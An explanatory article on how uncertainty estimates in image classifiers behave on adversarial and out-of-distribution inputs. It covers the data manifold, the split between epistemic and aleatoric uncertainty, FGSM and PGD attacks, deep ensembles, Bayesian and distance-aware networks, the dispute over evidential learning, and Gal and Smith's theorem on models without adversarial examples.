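# How uncertainty estimates behave on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs close to the training data

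## What do epistemic uncertainty, the data manifold and adversarial inputs mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers estimate how uncertain a prediction is from those probabilities or from the disagreement between several such networks. Research on these estimates is called uncertainty quantification. One of its main practical uses is deciding whether to accept a network's prediction or have a person look at the picture instead.

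In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a system in which an algorithm handles a mammogram alone when its certainty is high and otherwise refers the image to a radiologist. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) had already found, in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, that referring uncertain cases can improve the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs.

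Suppose somebody alters a mammogram before it reaches the system. The change is too slight for a person to notice, but it makes the algorithm's correct answer wrong while keeping the uncertainty low, so the system issues its answer and no radiologist sees the image. Something similar happened in an experiment in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), where a classifier had to tell natural images from AI-generated ones. Under the stronger of two attacks, at the highest strength tested, the classifier labelled every AI-generated image as natural and became overly confident in that label. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class may go unquestioned.

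A good uncertainty estimate should be high for unfamiliar inputs, so it might flag an altered picture, which is in some sense unlike anything in the training data. The picture looks unchanged to a person, so explaining how it differs from the training data takes some geometry.

### The data manifold

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each number can take 256 values, which gives about 10^7,398 possible images. Almost all of them are noise. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture.

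Photographs fill a tiny part of this space. Brightening a photograph of a horse a little gives another photograph of a horse, while changing every pixel independently gives a horse behind static. The data manifold is the thin region in which natural examples are thought to lie. It is usually pictured as a sheet of paper in a room, with two directions along the sheet and one leading off it. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of image manifolds from distances between neighbouring images, using the fact that in a region of *d* dimensions the number of neighbours within a radius *r* grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*. Their estimates were 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they counted, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 150,528 numbers each. If those figures are anywhere near right, a CIFAR-10 image can vary in a couple of dozen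 directions and remain a natural picture, while some 3,000 others lead away from the manifold.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough, though. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a test on 698 pictures of one sculpted face in which only the camera position and the lighting vary, so the intrinsic dimension should be three. Eight estimators gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. On images of the handwritten digit 1, their estimates ranged from about 8 to 85.

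Picturing the manifold as a single sheet is also a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the classes of common image datasets form separate pieces, mostly with differing dimensions. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) likewise treats each class as its own connected piece, and notes that researchers can estimate the geometry of real datasets only coarsely. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) adds that real images concentrate near such a surface, not exactly on it. An image can therefore be more or less off the manifold, and nobody can measure how far off a real photograph is with much precision. Claims that an altered image lies off the manifold usually rest on an argument or on artificial data with known geometry.

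### The edge of the data and the decision boundary

The word "boundary" can refer to the edge of the data, where training examples stop, or to the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one label to another. The decision boundary may run through the middle of the data, and it continues far beyond the training examples because an ordinary classifier outputs a label for every one of the 10^7,398 possible images.

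A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 lies on the decision boundary but well inside the training data. A "garbage" image resembles nothing in the training set, so it lies outside the data, yet it can be far from any decision boundary and still get a label with high probability. The literature on classifiers with a reject option names these two reasons to decline an answer separately. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the term *ambiguity rejection* when the label itself is unclear and *novelty rejection* when there was little or no training data.

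Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, used the data manifold to explain why small alterations can fool a network. A photograph may be far from the decision boundary along the manifold, but a small distortion will probably push it off the manifold, where the boundary may be much closer. If this explanation is complete, a network whose uncertainty rises as soon as an input leaves the manifold would detect the attack.

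Adversarial inputs probably don't all lie off the data manifold. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, describe an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. Gilmer's group trained a network on 50 million points and found errors even when searching only on the spheres. Malinin and Gales also accept that attacks along the manifold exist, and regard them as unavoidable for any classifier that makes mistakes. An uncertainty estimate that responds only to distance from the data would miss these attacks.

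### Two parts of uncertainty

The two boundaries correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data themselves. Gal and Smith's examples are a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and a fair coin, for which the best possible forecast is 50:50 no matter how many tosses one has watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty should peak along a decision boundary where classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty should rise beyond the edge of the data.

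Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models that all fit the training data, such as networks trained from different random starts (a deep ensemble) or networks sampled from a probability distribution over weights (a Bayesian neural network). The models should agree on inputs where the training examples determine the answer, and disagree elsewhere because each model's answer is rather arbitrary.

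The standard formula turns this into numbers by means of entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p_c$ over the classes, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For models with weights $w$ that give predictions $p_w$ for an input $x$,

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

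The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the individual models' entropies. The last term is the mutual information between the label $y$ and the weights, which is how much we would learn about which weights are right if we were told the true label of $x$. In practice, we compute it by subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

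Two models and two classes are enough to see how it behaves.

| Probability of class A (model 1, model 2) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

When one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, both predictions are confident but they conflict, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. When both models give 0.50, their predictions match and indicate an ambiguous input, so the epistemic part is zero. Total uncertainty is the same in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them.

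The dangerous row is the one where both models give class A a probability of 0.99. The formula doesn't use the true label, so if class A is wrong, both parts of the uncertainty are still close to zero, and a system that relies on either will accept the wrong answer.

The row with 0.60 and 0.40 shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The models favour different labels, yet the epistemic part is only 0.020 because each prediction is itself uncertain. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes two more problems. Mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and existing estimators perform almost at random once the data contain appreciable noise. The paper instead uses the variance of each class probability across models. Gillis and Trappenberg also cover measures that compare the models pair by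 pair. All of these alternatives may well measure disagreement better, but they are also zero when the models agree, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features they receive. For example, a digit that is ambiguous at low resolution may be legible at a higher one.

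### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. The usual limit on its size is a perturbation budget ε. Under the most common convention, no single number in the image may change by more than ε. The attacker looks for the change η that solves

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase it.

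Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which does this in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM moves every number by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights have average size *m* and there are *n* inputs, the attack shifts the output by ε*mn*. Suppose ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record on a scale from 0 to 1. With 3,072 inputs, the shift is then about 12*m*, the same as moving a dozen typical numbers from one end of their range to the other. No single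 change is visible, but the total is large because every change shifts the output in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, the changes mostly cancel out.

On CIFAR-10 images, with ε at 0.1 and pixel values that had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, a network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Networks from 2014 are now only of historical interest, but this result shows that adversarial inputs caused confident errors from the start.

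Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and takes a small step of size α. If the result is outside the set $S$ of allowed changes, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point (a projection, written $\Pi$). The attacker then repeats these steps. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM approximates as linear. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But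 their evidence concerns the loss on the label, and an attacker who also wants low uncertainty has to optimise a different quantity.

Both methods need the gradient, which requires access to the model's weights. An attack that uses this access is called *white-box*. In a *black-box* attack the weights are hidden, so the attacker either queries the model and observes its outputs or builds the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers to the target. It often does, but black-box attacks are less effective. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples to make it more robust kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones. When the target is an average over several models, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends taking the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. Averaging the separate gradients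 usually produces a weaker attack, which can make a model look robust when it isn't.

An attacker can also choose perturbations to change the uncertainty score instead of the loss. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small perturbations of this kind nearly erased the difference in entropy between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

### Near and far out-of-distribution inputs

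Unfamiliar inputs also occur without an attacker. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source that the training data do not cover. In image classification, this generally means that its true label is not one of the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, divides such inputs by difficulty. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, such as bottles or apples. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes.

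Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide the test sets for ImageNet, with its thousand diverse classes, by meaning, so they sorted the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD includes SSB-hard, a set of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's own, and far-OOD includes photographs of plants from iNaturalist. Because of this sorting, the finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet is partly true by construction. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same division.

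"Close to the training data" can thus mean close in content or close in pixels. A CIFAR-100 apple is close in content and, as a natural photograph, lies on or near the manifold, but it may differ from every training image in nearly all its pixels. The classifier has no correct label for the apple, so it should reject the image. An adversarially altered truck is close in pixels and probably slightly off the manifold. Its correct label is one of the classifier's options, so the classifier should ideally choose that label, with rejection as the fallback. A method that does well on one kind of input needs a separate test on the other.

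### Selective prediction and its scores

The mammogram system uses selective prediction, which means the model answers when its uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ and rejects the input otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines *selective risk* as the average loss on accepted inputs. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is the error rate among them. Lowering τ reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if inputs with higher uncertainty tend to have higher loss. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

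Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong. If it rejects none, coverage is 100% and the risk is 10%. If it rejects the 200 most uncertain pictures, and 80 of the errors are among them, coverage falls to 80% and the risk to 2.5% (20 errors in 800 answers). Now suppose an attacker alters 50 of the correctly answered pictures so that the answers become wrong but the uncertainty stays below τ. The risk rises to 8.75% (70 errors in 800 answers), but coverage stays at 80%, so an operator who monitors only the rejection rate would not notice the change.

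Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a few highly confident errors dominate this area. At very low coverage, the model answers so few inputs that one confident mistake can push the risk close to 100%. The paper proposes using the area under a different curve, which plots accepted errors as a share of all inputs, accepted or not. In the example above, that share rises from 2% to 7%. Because attackers try to produce confident errors, the choice of area may change the result of a comparison between two defences.

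The usual score for OOD detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.6, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means that the detector tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as safer than familiar ones.

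A method that does well at selective prediction can do less well at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) used total uncertainty for selective prediction, and a single ordinary network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods. For far-OOD detection, the benchmark used epistemic uncertainty where a method provides it, and deep ensembles clearly beat the single network.

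## How do neural networks estimate their epistemic uncertainty?

In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the single ordinary network's uncertainty comes only from its output probabilities. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more information. Some methods measure how much the predictions of several models disagree. Others use one network and measure how far an input lies from the training examples in *feature space*, whose coordinates are the numbers the network computes from an image just before it picks a label.

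### The softmax score

A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The simplest uncertainty scores are one minus the highest class probability and the entropy of the class probabilities. Both need no extra training and only one pass through the network.

Nothing in this formula raises the score for unfamiliar inputs. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give about 79%, 11% and 11%. If familiar images tend to produce larger logits overall, softmax discards that information. A strange image gets a confident label whenever its features happen to make one logit much larger than the others. Malinin and Gales therefore regard the output of a standard network as measuring only aleatoric uncertainty.

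Engineers often use *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data so that, for example, predictions with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this corrects confidence on familiar data but does not by itself help with unfamiliar inputs. The softmax score can still be useful. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier comparison in which the score competed well with MC dropout on text, and another in which it failed on some tasks once the test data had shifted.

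### Distributions over weights

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a distribution over them. Engineers choose a prior $p(w)$ before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data $D$ to give the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

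In practice, one samples several sets of weights, runs the input through each network, averages the probabilities and computes the mutual information. The networks should disagree more as an input moves away from the training data. Whether they do depends on the prior and the approximation, which Malinin and Gales consider hard to choose well for networks with tens of millions of weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most exact way to draw the samples. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push and follows its motion for many small steps, each of which requires a gradient over the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Over a long enough run, the accepted positions follow the posterior. Feng and colleagues say HMC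 is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights, whereas ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million. Each sample is also a complete network to store and run. HMC therefore serves mainly as a reference, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimisation. It starts from a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts $q$ to maximise

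$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big)$$

The first term favors weights that predict the training labels. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior and discourages $q$ from becoming narrower than the data justify. Each weight now has a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of trainable parameters. Each prediction takes several passes with sampled weights.

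The main weakness of the usual approximations to a large network's posterior, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain, is that they settle on one of its many peaks, which are separated by regions of poor weights. The samples are variations on a single solution, so their predictions differ too little.

Function-space variational inference optimises over the functions that a network's weights produce instead of over the weights. This seems sensible, since very different weights can define the same function and only the predictions matter to the user. In 2024, Feng and colleagues considered it the state of the art for uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks.

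### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, so that units do not depend too closely on each other. MC dropout keeps dropout on at test time. The same image goes through the network perhaps 30 times, each time with different units off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and how much they vary is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than with ordinary dropout, and Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the method as a widely used baseline and a light option where computing power is scarce.

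The thinned networks sampled by dropout share most of their weights, so their outputs are highly correlated and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) also doubted that dropout approximates a posterior at all, because a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate without reference to the data.

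A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, five by default. Each network trains on all the data, but with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. The classical way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the training set, but this made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The original recipe also has an optional step in which each network trains on FGSM-altered copies of its images, with ε at 1% of the input range, to keep predictions smooth around the training examples.

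An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times the storage. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, and attribute their success to random starts that lead the members to separate peaks of the posterior. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Methods that imitate an ensemble with fewer resources often lose the disagreement between members. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share one weight matrix, which each modifies with its own small set of multipliers. The survey cites 2026 work reporting that these members compute nearly the same function and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

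No term in an ensemble's loss rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, so the members disagree there only if their random starts led them to learn different rules. If every training photograph of a ship shows open water, an ensemble of five networks may all learn to label water as "ship". They would then confidently give a photograph of a swimmer the same wrong label, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be near zero. Exact sampling from the posterior would not necessarily help, because most of the weights that fit the data might also rely on the water. There is also evidence of *epistemic collapse*, in which the measured disagreement shrinks as models grow.

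### Distance in feature space

A distance-aware network needs only one model. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) computes a feature vector $f(x)$ for the image and keeps a centroid $e_c$ for each class, roughly the average feature vector of that class's training images. It scores each class with a radial kernel, which in simplified form is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

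The network predicts the class with the highest score, and its uncertainty is high when that score is low. An image's score for a class is 0.61 at a distance of σ from the class's centroid and 0.01 at 3σ. An image far from every centroid can score low for all classes because the scores, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to one.

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) and the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) put a Gaussian process on top of the features. This is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Training examples pin the function down in their neighbourhood, and further away the variance returns to its prior level. With one noise-free training point, a prior variance of 1 and a kernel of width ℓ, the variance at distance $d$ is

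$$1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$$

This is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and practically 1 at 3ℓ.

An exact Gaussian process has to compare every pair of training examples, which takes too much computation on a large dataset, so DUE and SNGP both approximate it. DUE trains with a variational objective and averages samples to get its probabilities. SNGP approximates the kernel with random features and, by default, rescales the logits by a factor that depends on the variance, so that high variance moves the probabilities towards uniform. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods, with calibration and out-of-distribution detection comparable to a deep ensemble's for close to the computation of a single forward pass.

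All of this assumes that strange images have strange features. Training a classifier rewards only features that separate the classes. If wheels are enough to distinguish trucks from everything else in the training set, the network may discard the rest of the picture, and a pram will then land next to the trucks. This is *feature collapse*, and no Gaussian process can repair it because it receives only the features. Distance-aware methods therefore constrain the feature map, ideally so that for any two images $x$ and $x'$

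$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

The lower bound stops the map from squashing different images together, and the upper bound stops a small change in the image from moving the features a long way. To get these bounds, DUQ uses a gradient penalty and SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch any vector. Many image networks consist of residual layers, which output their input plus a correction. If the correction multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

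The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten such layers, the overall factor can be anywhere from about 0.001 to 58. The lower bound also can't hold for every pair of images once a network reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features, because any continuous map to fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same point. The lost directions may not matter for natural images, but an attacker can search for ones that do. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the reliability of these methods is sensitive to architecture and training details.

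A network that preserved distances perfectly would have a different problem with inputs close to the data. If an image of a truck were altered slightly, its features would stay close to the original's, so the uncertainty would hardly rise. In a network that preserves distances less strictly, the same alteration might move the features to the "frog" centroid, where the uncertainty is also low.

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models, and DUQ, DUE and SNGP, which estimate it from distance to the training data. They changed each unfamiliar image in small gradient steps to increase the model's confidence in the label it already predicted. The attack badly distorted the uncertainty estimates of all four methods.

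### Evidential and Prior networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over the possible lists of class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, set out the standard computation. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes and adds one to get the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_k$, whose sum is $S$. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. The epistemic uncertainty is $K/S$, or *vacuity*. With three classes:

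| Evidence | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

Without evidence, the vacuity is 1 and the class probabilities are uniform. Strong but equal evidence for all classes gives the same probabilities with a low vacuity, which should indicate a familiar kind of ambiguity. Softmax probabilities can't separate these two cases. Hayta and colleagues show that a softmax classifier is a special case of a simplified evidential classifier, with $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$. Both give the same probabilities, but an ordinary softmax classifier never uses $S$, the sum of the $\alpha_k$.

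Much of the appeal of evidential deep learning is that one pass gives both the prediction and its uncertainty. The original loss combines the expected squared error on the label with a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Both terms use only training images, so an unfamiliar image gets little evidence only if its features differ from familiar ones. The uncertainty therefore acts as a kind of distance in feature space, though no formula measures that distance explicitly. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the data as an intentional result of the Dirichlet prior and the penalty. Tang and colleagues criticize the standard version because its penalty doesn't limit evidence for the correct class, so training can inflate the features and weights until even random noise gets a large amount of evidence.

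Prior Networks, introduced by Malinin and Gales, are also trained on out-of-distribution images, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The loss trains the network to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution for in-distribution images and a flat one for out-of-distribution images. The quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on how well the added images represent the inputs the network later receives. Posterior Networks don't need the extra data. They estimate the density of training examples in feature space and assign evidence to each input in proportion to that density.

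### The dispute over evidential methods

Epistemic uncertainty should, by definition, shrink towards zero on familiar inputs as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential methods it doesn't. Several losses with different motivations turn out to fit the same fixed target,

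$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\, p(k \mid x), \qquad \nu = 1/\lambda$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and λ is the weight that the engineer gives to the penalty. The parameters add up to $K + \nu$, so the ideal vacuity is $K/(K+\nu)$. For ten classes this is 0.09 if λ is 0.01, and 0.5 if λ is 0.1. The number of training examples doesn't appear in it. In experiments with growing training sets, accuracy improved while the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are really out-of-distribution detectors, which learn to make $S$ large on familiar inputs and have no statistical basis for calling the result epistemic uncertainty.

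Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested evidential networks on an artificial problem with one input variable and two classes. As a reference, they drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the predictions varied. The spread that evidential networks reported differed substantially from this reference, especially in the region without training data, and the difference remained when the penalty weight was changed by orders of magnitude. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. In their view, the reported values are meaningful only for comparing inputs, not as absolute amounts.

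Another criticism, made in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), is that the predictions of real Bayesian networks rarely follow a Dirichlet distribution.

Defenders have replied by reinterpreting what vacuity measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, present the evidence as counts in a weighted form of Bayesian updating. On their account, vacuity measures *distributional uncertainty*, the spread of the class probabilities for one fixed network, and never measured uncertainty about the weights. They show that the mutual information between the label and these probabilities approaches $(K-1)/2S$ when $S$ is large, so it falls in proportion to the vacuity $K/S$. They accept that neither quantity goes to zero with unlimited data.

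On CIFAR-10 images with added snow, noise and other corruptions, vacuity rose together with two standard measures of distributional uncertainty, while disagreement within an ensemble showed a different pattern. The agreement among the three evidential measures is weaker support than it seems, because they all come from the same Dirichlet output and shrink as $S$ grows. The experiment can't show whether $S$ is right on unfamiliar images. The paper's improved version separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers much better than the standard method, with an area under the precision-recall curve (a relative of the AUROC) of 93% against 79%. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, it scored 85% against 84%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

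Tang and colleagues defend a repaired version of the approach. They use variational inference to derive a loss that penalises evidence for every class, and they compute the evidence from the angle between an image's features and a learned prototype for each class. The cosine of an angle can't exceed 1, so the evidence for a class has an upper limit. The repaired network closely resembles DUQ, which uses centroids, and feature collapse would affect it in the same way.

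The two sides of the debate over evidential learning agree more than their papers' titles suggest. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to study search-engine clicks, treats vacuity, the method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, as a useful heuristic and not an exact measurement. Shen and colleagues also accept its use for out-of-distribution detection. A system that rejects the most uncertain inputs only needs to rank them correctly, so the absolute size of the vacuity matters little. That size matters more when an engineer wants to know whether more data would help.

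As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this was among the best methods they tested, both for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for selective prediction. The evidential network needs only one pass at test time, but several other networks must be trained first. Its uncertainty again measures disagreement between those networks, so it inherits any mistake they share.

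## Should uncertainty rise as inputs leave the data?

Gal and Smith proved that a network would have no adversarial examples if its epistemic uncertainty reliably rose away from the training data and it had the right symmetries. Later theorems show that standard networks behave differently far from the data. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the model and about an input's distance from the data.

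### An ideal model without adversarial examples

Under Gal and Smith's definition, an input is an adversarial example only if the model labels it with high probability, which they suggest means above 0.9 when there are two classes. The input must also either lie far from the training data, as garbage images do, or result from a small change to a confidently labelled input and get a different label. An altered image that leaves the model unsure therefore does not meet this definition.

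The theorem requires the model to share the invariances of the data, so if shifting a digit by a pixel never changes its true label, the shift must not change the model's output. It also requires epistemic uncertainty to be high everywhere except close to a training image or a transformed copy of one. Gal and Smith further assume that no training image appears with two labels, that the output changes continuously with the input, and that every network in the posterior gives each training image its correct label with probability 1.

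The proof starts from a training image of class A. All the networks give class A a probability of 1, so their average is also 1. Because the output is continuous, the average stays above 0.9 within some ball around the image, though the ball may be very small. A perturbation that stays inside the ball can't change the label. The same holds for every shifted or otherwise transformed copy of the image, since the model gives the copies the same output as the original.

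Outside all of these balls, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 90:10 split. Mutual information is never larger than total uncertainty, so the entropy of the averaged prediction also exceeds 0.325 nats, and neither class can have a probability above 0.9. The model can therefore be confident only inside a ball, where its label is right.

The first condition keeps the model useful. A look-up table that accepted only exact copies of its training images would also have no adversarial examples, but it would reject every new photograph. If the model has all the invariances of the data, transformed copies of the training images can cover every natural input.

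The second condition assumes most of what the theorem concludes, and Gal and Smith note that they have not proved such a model exists. No continuous model with two classes can satisfy the condition as literally stated. At the edge of a ball the average has only just fallen to 0.9, so the total uncertainty is exactly 0.325 nats and the epistemic part can't be larger. A real network could at best come close, and how close depends on how quickly its uncertainty rises. Gal and Smith think the main difficulty with practical Bayesian networks is that their approximations raise the uncertainty too slowly.

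### A test with a known image density

To test the idea, Gal and Smith needed images for which they knew the true density of the data. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a generative network that turns any point on a two-dimensional map into an image. They kept the 0s, 1s and 4s, placed a small Gaussian bump on the map at each digit's position, and added up the bumps to get a density. Then they drew 5,000 points from that density and decoded them into training images, which they called Manifold MNIST.

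When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell on average with each step, even while the images still resembled the original digits. This supports the view that adversarial images lie off the manifold, at least in this dataset. They then sampled a Bayesian network with HMC and measured its uncertainty, as mutual information, over a grid of points on the map. This uncertainty was strongly correlated with the density and was high where training images were rare.

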